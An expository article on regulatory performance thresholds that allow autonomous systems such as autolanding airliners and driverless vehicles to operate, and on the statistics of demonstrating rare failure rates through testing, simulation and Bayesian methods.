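# Performance thresholds that make autonomous operation lawful

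## How a fixed law can let a machine act alone once it performs well enough

A performance threshold is the level of demonstrated performance at which a standing law permits a system to operate without a human in control. The law forbids the system to act alone until someone has shown that it reaches that level, then permits it to do so without any change to the law. Rules of roughly this kind exist for aircraft, road vehicles, medical software and some weapons. By contrast, crossing the capability thresholds that AI developers set for their own models brings new restrictions.

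An airliner may land itself in fog too thick for its pilots to see the runway in time, provided its manufacturer has shown an aviation authority that aircraft of that design would miss the touchdown zone rarely enough, on the order of once in a million landings. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets this criterion in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). The pilots supervise while the equipment flies the aircraft onto the runway. EASA wrote the criterion once, for any aeroplane with such equipment, so a new design doesn't need a vote by a legislature. EASA's staff decide whether the evidence for each design is good enough.

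### The six parts of a threshold regime

Every regime of this sort has six parts, though lawmakers often scatter them over several documents.

1. A standing prohibition or condition. The vehicle safety chapter of the United States Code (2023), for instance, prohibits the manufacture, sale and import of vehicles that do not comply with federal standards. Without some such default, good performance would have nothing to unlock.
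2. A threshold, which may be a number, a description of good behaviour or a list of things the developer must have done.
3. A form of evidence. For automatic landing this is computer analysis across different weights, winds and aircraft settings, with test flights to check that the analysis matches reality.
4. A body that judges the evidence: a public authority, a technical service working for one, or in some systems the manufacturer itself.
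5. A permission limited to an operational design domain, meaning the conditions (places, speeds, weather, users) in which a system has approval to operate.
6. A way to withdraw the permission or correct the product. American vehicle law has defect notices, mandatory remedies and recalls.

The operational design domain matters more than its place on the list suggests, because meeting a threshold means little until one knows where the machine met it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs driverless vehicles, defines the domain by environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. As first issued, the regulation covered only vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in designated facilities. In aviation, the equivalent limits go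 into the aircraft's flight manual. A narrower domain can make the threshold easier to meet. A developer whose vehicle drives badly in snow can leave snow out of the application, and EASA will adjust the limit on sideways error at touchdown if the manual confines the aircraft to wider runways.

Withdrawing a permission depends on in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of performance data after approval. Without it, the permission would rest indefinitely on what the applicant could show when it applied.

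### Outcomes, conduct and process

One kind of threshold, an outcome threshold, is a rate of failure or harm. In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for bringing driverless vehicles to market. It bases the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand vehicles running day and night would cause about one death every fourteen months. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no "unreasonable risk", which the Commission defines as a risk greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

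Aviation regulators make the same comparison. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) and the provisions that follow it require automatic landing to be no less safe than manual landing. To show compliance, an applicant may not scale down the probability of a failure by arguing that pilots will make most landings by hand.

A conduct threshold requires the machine to act as a good human would in the same situation. The new United Nations rules for automated driving systems (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged) partly take this form. They require performance to match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026, but the binding version is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026)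 issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months.

"Competent" is vague, and regulators can turn parts of it into arithmetic. Take a car that cuts in front of a driverless vehicle. The European Commission requires the driverless vehicle to avoid the collision whenever the time to collision, measured at the moment of the cut-in, is greater than

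v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, and β is the vehicle's maximum braking, set at 6 m/s² when every passenger has a seat and a belt. ρ is the delay before emergency braking starts, set at 0.1 seconds, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force, set at 0.3 seconds. The first term is the braking distance divided by the closing speed, and the other two account for the delay and the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the sum is 1.64 seconds. If the vehicle has more warning than that, it must avoid the collision, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. If it has less, it may try to make the collision less severe instead of avoiding it, but only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

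A conduct threshold may start from what a good human driver would do and end up requiring more than any human could do. This one is hard to call a human standard any longer, because the same annex gives approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to react when a driverless vehicle turns across its path, fifteen times as long as it gives the machine.

A process threshold measures what the developer has done, such as miles driven, hazards analysed and audits passed. The UN drafts rely heavily on this kind of threshold. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, documented safety arguments and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin found no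 objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft it reviewed. It found sentences such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which nobody can test as written.

Strictly speaking, a process is not a level of performance, and Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* treats rules that make firms plan towards a public goal as a separate type from rules that specify results. Officials use the terms less carefully. Coglianese's slides on regulatory design record a committee's complaint that the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" are inconsistent and misleading, partly because some people call management rules performance-based too. The confusion matters when somebody asks what an approval proves. The public cares about deaths per hour, but nobody can count them until large numbers of vehicles are on the road. A track test of conduct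 gives an answer in an afternoon, but only for the situations that somebody thought to stage. An audit of process is always feasible, but a conscientious firm can pass it and still build a dangerous machine. The Commission's 2022 regulation combines all of these, which seems sensible because none is sufficient alone.

### Type approval, self-certification and the safety case

Type approval is an authority's certificate, given before sale, that a design meets the rules. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use type approval. Under a 1958 UN agreement, participating countries recognise one another's approvals, according to the law firm Covington's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

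Vehicle makers in the United States self-certify, meaning that they declare their own vehicles compliant with the rules without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, notes that it does no pre-market permitting. Under the United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the manufacturer certifies compliance when it delivers the vehicle to the dealer. It may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

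The European system puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must persuade an authority before the first sale. An American manufacturer sells first, and it is then largely up to the government to find any fault. Self-certification also needs a standard to certify against, and Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. American federal law therefore had a prohibition, a certificate and a recall power, but no threshold for deciding whether the machine can drive.

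A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A shuttle company might claim that its vehicle will not hit a pedestrian who steps out at night within its approved district. It would argue that the sensors detect a person at well over the stopping distance, and it would attach track tests, simulation runs and road logs as evidence. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the case, for example by objecting that all the test pedestrians wore light clothing.

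Under the binding UN regulation, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case. A parallel text for countries such as the United States, Canada and China allows for a designated assessor. This approach still fits awkwardly with American law, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, and a safety case is an argument that a reviewer has to find convincing.

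### Performance-based regulation

Regulators have long specified the result and left the design to the maker, and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania has written about this method for more than two decades. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop with officials from a dozen government agencies. It contrasts a performance standard, which fixes the outcome, with a design standard, which fixes the means. Performance standards can be loose or tight. A loose one might require a railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one might require the railway to keep it at least three feet from the track. The loose version leaves more to the judgement of both the railway and the inspector.

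Regulators like the method because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply, a rule about results can survive a change of technology, and regulators tend to know less about a product than its maker does. The last reason matters a great deal for machines that learn their behaviour from data. An official can require a vehicle not to hit cyclists but could not write down how its neural network should recognise them.

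In return, the agency must be able to "specify, measure, and monitor" performance, in the words of Coglianese and colleagues. Specifying it can be difficult. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's 2017 essay in The Regulatory Review, describes how American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers met the standard with air bags that created additional risk for children and smaller adults.

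Measuring performance is the hardest part of applying a fixed threshold to autonomous machines. A regulator can monitor a smokestack continuously, but it cannot observe the rate of a rare catastrophe that way, so someone has to predict the rate, usually by simulation. No simulation covers every scenario, and each one contains assumptions about how people and equipment behave. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models too favorably without intending to deceive anyone. Most of the machines relevant here have this measurement problem, because failures such as fatal crashes and missed runways are rare.

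Monitoring is also difficult because a system may change after it passes. The workshop's example was a building converted to a new use, whose fire protection no longer matched the original predictions. A driverless car may likewise no longer perform as predicted after a software update. Some agencies watch for early signs, such as how often a nuclear plant shuts down, so that they can step in before an accident.

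Performance-based regulation is popular, but it is less clear how well it works. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, calls the case for it "largely theoretical and conjectural" and finds little empirical research either way. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as braking a car, but expect more difficulty with general-purpose models because their uses vary so much.

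### What a fixed law gains and what it gives up

Once the rule exists, a new design can be approved faster because it needs only evidence and a decision, not new legislation. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, sees the ability to adapt the means of compliance over time as a key benefit of the US aviation regulator's performance-based approach. But creating the rule can take years of legal work. The UN text took roughly ten years to finalise, by Sidley's account, and the forum also had to amend about 90 existing vehicle regulations so that they would still make sense for vehicles with no driver's controls.

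A performance threshold also avoids favoring one technology over another. EASA's landing criteria apply to aircraft guided by the conventional instrument landing system, by microwave signals or by corrected satellite navigation, and a better guidance system would not have to wait for a vote that its rivals could lobby against.

Under a threshold regime, the legislature gives up the decision, or at least the part that matters most. How much risk strangers should bear for the sake of a machine is a political question, and whoever sets the threshold and judges the evidence answers it. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, see a "democratic deficit" where industry supplies the technical standards for AI, but they see an equally serious problem in the opposite case, where legislatures cannot turn their wishes into technical requirements quickly enough. According to Coglianese and colleagues,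 the decision shifts as the analysis grows more complex, because fewer people can take part and officials come to rely on outside experts or accept the applicant's own analysis too readily.

The European figure for driverless vehicles, one death per ten million hours, appears in a footnote to an annex of an implementing regulation, and only as a figure that "could be considered". The European Commission adopted the regulation after a technical committee on motor vehicles had given its opinion. A parliament asked to vote on the number would have had to debate it in public. Elected governments do keep one form of control, because the regulation leaves member states free to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate and operate in their traffic. A vehicle with a valid European approval can therefore still face national limits on where and how it drives.

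## How much testing it takes to prove a failure rate

Once an authority sets a limit, such as one death in ten million hours, an applicant has to show that its machine meets it. The obvious method is to run the machine for a long time and count the failures, but when failures are rare, this takes far more hours than most people expect.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same chance r of failing in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small.

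Now a tester drives n miles and sees no failure. A high r would have made such a clean run unlikely, and by convention the tester rules out any rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so

r ≈ 3 / n

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate compatible with a failure-free test at 95% confidence. After 3,000 miles without a failure, the tester can claim that the car fails no more than once in a thousand miles, but can't claim a lower rate. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular car's failure rate is within the bound.

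The bound requires 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to miles. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

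The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. A death during the test also changes the required distance. If the plan allows for one death from the start, the distance at 95% confidence is about 435 million miles.

### Showing that a car is safer than people

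Matching human drivers is a modest aim, and Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to show that it beats them. They supposed that the fleet's true death rate, λ, was 20% below the human rate, H, and used a standard formula:

n = λ [(a + b) / (H − λ)]²

Here a is 1.645, the value for 95% confidence. The value of b is 0 if the tester wants an even chance of detecting a real improvement, and 0.842 for an 80% chance. The same hundred cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles (225 years) for an even chance and 11 billion miles (518 years) for an 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small improvements are impractical to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

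Kalra and Paddock admit that even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if a fleet takes decades to collect its evidence, the rate it is compared with will probably change in the meantime.

In another respect the figures are too pessimistic, because they depend on the choice of 20%. The formula uses an approximation that needs about 30 or more failures, so it is unreliable for very safe fleets, but an exact calculation is easy. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a better than 80% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allows at most two deaths. That distance is a twentieth of the headline number.

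### Passing a bad machine and failing a good one

A dangerous machine may pass a test by luck, or a safe one may fail. The table gives the chance that a car passes a test that allows no deaths, for two test lengths.

| The car's true death rate | Passes 64 million miles | Passes 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the human rate | 25% | under 1% |
| Equal to the human rate | 50% | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 71% | 22% |
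| A tenth of the human rate | 93% | 74% |
| A hundredth of the human rate | 99% | 97% |

The longer test rejects nearly all cars that are less safe than human drivers, but it also rejects 78% of cars that are twice as safe. When a safer car is rejected, people keep driving and causing deaths at the current rate. A shorter test approves more of the safer cars, but also more of the less safe ones.

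Reducing both errors at once requires a longer test that a fleet can pass despite some deaths. Kalra and Paddock's 5-billion-mile test passes a fleet no better than human drivers 5% of the time, and half the time it fails a fleet that is 20% better. Their 11-billion-mile test keeps the first risk at 5% and cuts the second to 20%. The additional 6 billion miles protect only the applicant, which is relevant to proposals that applicants pay for the testing.

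### Second attempts

The 5% risk of a false pass applies to a single attempt. Suppose a car no safer than a human driver can retake the 275-million-mile test after each failure, starting again from zero. Over five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Over ten attempts, it is about 40%. If ten companies each submit one such car, the chance that the authority approves at least one is also about 40%.

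An authority can correct for this by requiring a higher confidence level for each attempt. With five attempts at 99% confidence, the combined risk is back to about 5%, but each attempt needs 422 million clean miles.

Extending a test has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Suppose a company records one death in its first 275 million miles and asks to continue to 435 million, the distance at which one death would have been acceptable. It would have stopped and claimed success if there had been no deaths in the first 275 million miles, so the extension gives it a second chance to pass. The risk of passing a car that is only as safe as a human driver rises from 5% to 7.6%. An authority therefore needs to know the stopping rule before the test begins and to see every attempt.

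### Why testing cannot prove very reliable software

Road deaths are frequent by aviation standards. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about 3 in 10 million hours of driving. The most often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of one such failure.

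Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, calculated what it would take to test for that kind of number. Their example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a tester with one unit would wait over a million years to see it fail, and a tester with 10,000 units would wait 114 years. (Readers who compare this paper with the RAND report should note that the symbols α and β swap places. Butler and Finelli assume a good system until the test shows otherwise, so their α is the risk of failing a good one.)

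Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by repairing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six experimental programs. For one program, they projected that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in it requires another long run without failures.

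Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. To show that a particular set of versions doesn't share such weaknesses, a tester would have to watch for joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures that were already too rare to test for.

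Littlewood and Strigini give a more general limit. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and sees it run for t hours without a failure, can give it only an even chance of running another t hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a guess about the next thousand but are very weak evidence about the next million. Greater confidence requires evidence from other sources.

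### Counting smaller crashes

Because deaths are rare, testers can prove a failure rate in fewer miles by counting a more common event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, since seat belts and air bags will continue to prevent crashes from causing deaths whoever is driving. Kalra and Paddock's figures are 1.6 million miles without a reported crash and 3.9 million without a reported injury, distances that a modest fleet can cover in a month or two.

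The method assumes that the ratio of crashes to deaths is the same for the machine as for people. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), offers some evidence on this. It covers about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo. It found 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. But the reduction varied with the type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. There was no visible reduction in crashes with cyclists, but there were only three such crashes, too few to rule out a large difference in either direction.

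The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars avoid serious crashes as well as minor ones, although the mix of crashes does change and a fleet could in principle avoid many minor crashes without avoiding many deaths. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than for people driving in the same places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which claims for bodily injury were 92% below those of the general driving population.

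Common events are also harder to define than deaths. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, while a robotaxi company had to tell the federal regulator even about scrapes that human drivers wouldn't normally report. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports and setting aside 78% of them as too minor, a method they describe as subjective. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the remaining crashes were empty, so part of the reduction in injuries came from having nobody in the car to injure, not from better driving.

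Developers used to publish how often a safety driver had to take over, which is a worse proxy than these. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that nobody should base a safety claim on extrapolating a fall in that rate.

### Starting from prior evidence

A company that puts a car on the road already knows something about it from design reviews, simulation and component checks. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a "prior", which describes how probable each failure rate is before the road test, and updates it with the results. With few or no failures, however, the answer depends mostly on the prior, so a prior chosen for convenience can make the estimate more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

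Conservative Bayesian methods ask the assessor for much less. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) sets out the general approach: take every prior that fits the available evidence, update each one, and report the worst result. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the RAND problem. Their assessor makes only one substantial claim, to be confident to degree θ that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. The worst prior that fits this claim puts probability θ on a car exactly a hundred times safer and all the rest on a car just worse than a human. To end up 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human, the assessor then needs

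n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

miles without a death, where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. If θ is 90%, this comes to 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 10%, it comes to 476 million. The break-even point lies at about 50%, so prior evidence saves driving only for someone who already thinks it as likely as not that the car is a hundred times safer than a person.

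That is a strong belief to hold about a car that has not yet driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could be based on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about the grounds for such confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, for instance, that record justifies only 11/12, or 92%, confidence in the next product. Even that figure assumes that each "success" meant reaching the required reliability, which developers can rarely show.

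After one death, an assessor using this method with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with roughly a billion using the usual textbook priors.

### Testing faster than real time

Simulation makes it easier to accumulate test miles. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation. If a simulated mile were worth as much as a real one, Waymo would already have had twice the distance that RAND estimated was needed for an even chance of proving a 20% improvement.

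A simulator can also skip uneventful miles. If a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles, a developer who simulates 30,000 cut-ins without a crash can use the zero-failure bound to claim that the car crashes in at most one out of 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one crash from this cause per 100 million miles. Showing the same on the road would take 300 million miles without such a crash.

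The multiplication is meaningful only if the developer knows how often dangerous cut-ins happen and the simulated drivers cut in the way real ones do. The simulation must also accurately reproduce how rain, glare and dirt affect the car's sensors, and the list of dangerous situations must be complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore limits its optimism to systems for which developers can provide a realistic simulation "with high confidence", and treats cars as a hard case because their surroundings vary so much. Automatic landing systems are easier to simulate, because runway approaches vary less and makers can check the simulator against test flights.

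Butler and Finelli add that testing takes longer for systems that make decisions more often. For a system that makes one decision a month, a computer taking a tenth of a second per decision could establish their one-in-a-billion figure in 16 days. A flight control system makes at least ten decisions a second, so the same test would take over a million years. More and faster computers would shorten the test, but something must still check each output, which can take longer than producing it.

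### Evidence that arrives after approval

The remaining way to accumulate enough miles is through public use. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, observed that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. This is a problem for a law that requires proof before deployment. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes in which companies, insurers and government share the liability, along with rules that are revised on a schedule as data come in.

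Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. Human drivers on comparable roads would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet no better than they are would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Under the zero-failure bound, it takes about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that a fleet's rate is no higher than the human one. Waymo had reached 271 million miles by June 2026, so a single company's fleet has now driven enough to test a claim about deaths directly.

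However, Waymo has kept changing its software and adding cities, so its miles were not all driven by the same system. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a change requires under their conservative method. Suppose a company updates the software of a car that has just completed its required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than twice what the original version had to drive.

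## Automatic landing: a one-in-a-million limit checked by simulation

Automatic landing is the oldest regime of this kind, and its regulators faced the testing problem decades before robotaxis existed. During the Second World War, British bombers sometimes returned at dawn to find all their airfields under fog, so the government set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit. Its engineers connected an autopilot to radio signals marking the approach path and to a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground and so shows when to raise the nose for touchdown. By December 1962 the system had made more than 10,000 safe landings, according to the Minister of Aviation's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1962).

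### Where the target came from

The makers asked the Air Registration Board, which then certified British civil aircraft, how reliable such a system had to be before it could carry passengers. *Aircraft system safety*, a 2006 doctoral thesis from City University in London, gives a second-hand account of the answer. The Board's statistics showed about one accident per million flying hours from all causes, and system failures contributed to about a tenth of those accidents. The Board therefore set the target for new systems at less than one failure in ten million hours, so that they would add no more risk than equipment failures already caused.

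Other histories give the target as one accident in ten million landings, rather than in ten million flight hours. The two targets are equal for a one-hour flight, but a seven-hour Atlantic crossing includes only one landing.

Whichever unit the Board meant, nobody could have made enough test landings to show that the system met the target. Under the zero-failure bound, 10,000 safe landings show only that accidents happen less than once in about 3,300 landings, a rate 3,000 times higher than the target. The Trident, the airliner in which British European Airways introduced the system, had made just over 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. Even with no accidents, that record would fall short by a factor of 600.

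Engineers therefore had to calculate the probability of an accident instead of counting accidents. They listed the ways in which the equipment could cause one, estimated the probability of each from the failure rates of the components, and added these up. Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments* credits automatic landing with changing how the industry assesses aircraft systems, because the equipment was far more complex than its predecessors and not obviously safe. Concorde's designers then extended the method to a whole aircraft. They assumed that about 100 different failures could each destroy it, and allowed each one a probability of less than one in a billion, which keeps the total below one in ten million. The billion-hour requirement that makes airliner software impossible to test originated in this calculation.

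Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, quotes the same reasoning from a 1982 textbook by Lloyd and Tye. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such catastrophe in thirty-odd years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never". Fleets have grown since then, and Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. At the same rate and the same hours per aircraft, a fleet of that size would have one such catastrophe every three years.

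The Concorde team also learned to beware of becoming "probability happy", the thesis's term for adjusting the numbers until they meet the target and no longer asking how the systems really behave.

For years, no published code included the threshold. In 1968, Mayes wrote in *Autolanding and Safety* that the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements contained no blind-landing criteria because the Board still kept them in technical notes and working drafts. Mayes, who worked for Smiths Industries, which made the equipment, attributed this to the Board's reluctance to devise "arbitrary rules" for something so new. By then, Tridents were already landing automatically with passengers aboard. Regulators and manufacturers worked out the standard together on particular aircraft before it became a general rule.

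### The touchdown box

EASA's current criteria are in Issue 2 of its specifications for all-weather operations, CS-AWO. The aircraft must touch down at least 60 m past the threshold, where the landing surface begins, and no more than 823 m past it, where the touchdown zone lights end. Its outermost wheels must stay within 21 m of the centre line, which leaves 1.5 m of pavement on each side of a 45 m wide runway. The landing must not exceed the structure's load limit, and the aircraft must not tilt so far that a wingtip, engine or propeller hits the ground before the wheels do.

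EASA requires only that a breach of any of these limits be "improbable". The numbers are in the accompanying guidance, and an applicant may depart from them if a particular aeroplane's characteristics justify it.

| Breach | Acceptable probability on average | With one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, measured at 914 m |
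| Outermost wheels more than 21 m from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller strike | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The "one in a million" applies to each limit separately. A design that only just met that rate for every limit could breach at least one of them about once in 240,000 landings. Most breaches would not be accidents. An aircraft that touches down 830 m along a long runway has missed the box but will stop normally, so the 10⁻⁶ here and the Board's 10⁻⁷ refer to different events.

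The last column is needed because an average can hide a bad case. For example, an aircraft that tends to land long on downhill runways might have a good average record across the world's runways, but passengers who regularly fly to an airport with such a runway would face a much higher risk. EASA therefore requires the applicant to hold each variable in turn at its most adverse value, let the others vary as usual, and show that the risk rises no more than tenfold. An applicant can use the same figures to show that the aircraft may land at a particular airport. For wind, EASA adjusts the allowance according to how often airports report winds of that strength.

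The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same box and averages in its circular AC 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. The circular isn't binding. It describes one acceptable way of complying with the law, and manufacturers may instead use equivalent European criteria that the two agencies have agreed on. The FAA also applies the touchdown limits to systems that only display guidance while a pilot flies by hand, so a pilot using one has to land in the box as often as an autopilot must. The analysis of those systems has to include the differences between individual pilots.

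### A simulator and a hundred landings

To show that an aircraft meets the limits, the applicant builds a computer model of it and its autopilot and simulates many landings. The weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, wind, turbulence and guidance-beam error vary between landings, with each value occurring as often as it does in service. EASA provides acceptable models for the wind and the beam. The ground just before the runway also matters, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below it. EASA has found features at real airports such as a six-metre sea wall just before the runway and a steep slope leading up to a hilltop runway.

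Flight tests, which have typically involved 100 landings, then check whether the model matches the aircraft. They provide very weak direct evidence about the miss rate, because 100 faultless landings show only that it is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million faultless landings.

They are much better evidence of how widely the touchdown points scatter. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022) contains a worked example in which a hypothetical aeroplane touches down, on average, about 457 m past the threshold, with a standard deviation of 67 m. If the touchdown points follow a normal distribution, the far end of the box is almost five and a half standard deviations from the average, and the chance of landing beyond it is about one in 40 million. If the standard deviation were 77 m, only 15% larger, the chance would be forty times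 as high, at one in a million, which is the most that EASA accepts.

A hundred landings are just about enough to detect a difference of that size. If their measured standard deviation is 67 m, the true value is below about 76 m at 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes that the normal curve still holds five standard deviations from the average, where a hundred landings will almost certainly produce no data. If a rare pattern of gusts just above the runway causes additional long landings, the curve will underestimate how often long landings happen, and the applicant will find out only if the wind model includes such gusts.

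EASA seems to recognise the limits of flight testing, because it asks for different evidence depending on how rare the failure is. While the aircraft rolls along the runway under automatic control, the point midway between its main wheels may stray more than 8.2 m from the centre line in fewer than 5% of landings. The applicant shows this mainly by flight test, at 90% confidence. Under the zero-failure bound, 45 landings within 8.2 m would be enough. Systems that must keep steering after a fault have to meet a second limit. Their outermost wheels may go more than 21 m from the centre line, at more than 40 knots, in fewer than one landing in a million. The applicant shows this by simulation, supported by flights.

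EASA also limits how far an applicant may extrapolate. Test pilots should try to land in the strongest steady wind for which the manufacturer wants approval. Since that wind may not occur during testing, EASA may accept four landings at 80% of it or more, if the flights match the simulation and the system still has control authority in reserve. An aircraft can therefore get approval for winds up to a quarter stronger than any it has landed in.

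EASA treats altitude in a similar way. Thin air makes an aircraft land faster, and an applicant who has tested at sea level may use simulation to claim airports up to 5,500 feet. To claim 8,000 feet, the applicant must fly tests at 5,000 feet or higher, and to claim 10,000 feet, it must fly them at 9,000. At 11,000 feet, simulation earns no credit, and the applicant has to land there. EASA publishes these limits in a table, and it gives simulation less credit as conditions become more extreme, which seems right.

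### What happens when something breaks

The FAA's average touchdown limits apply to equipment without faults. Separate limits apply after a fault, and they depend on how the system responds.

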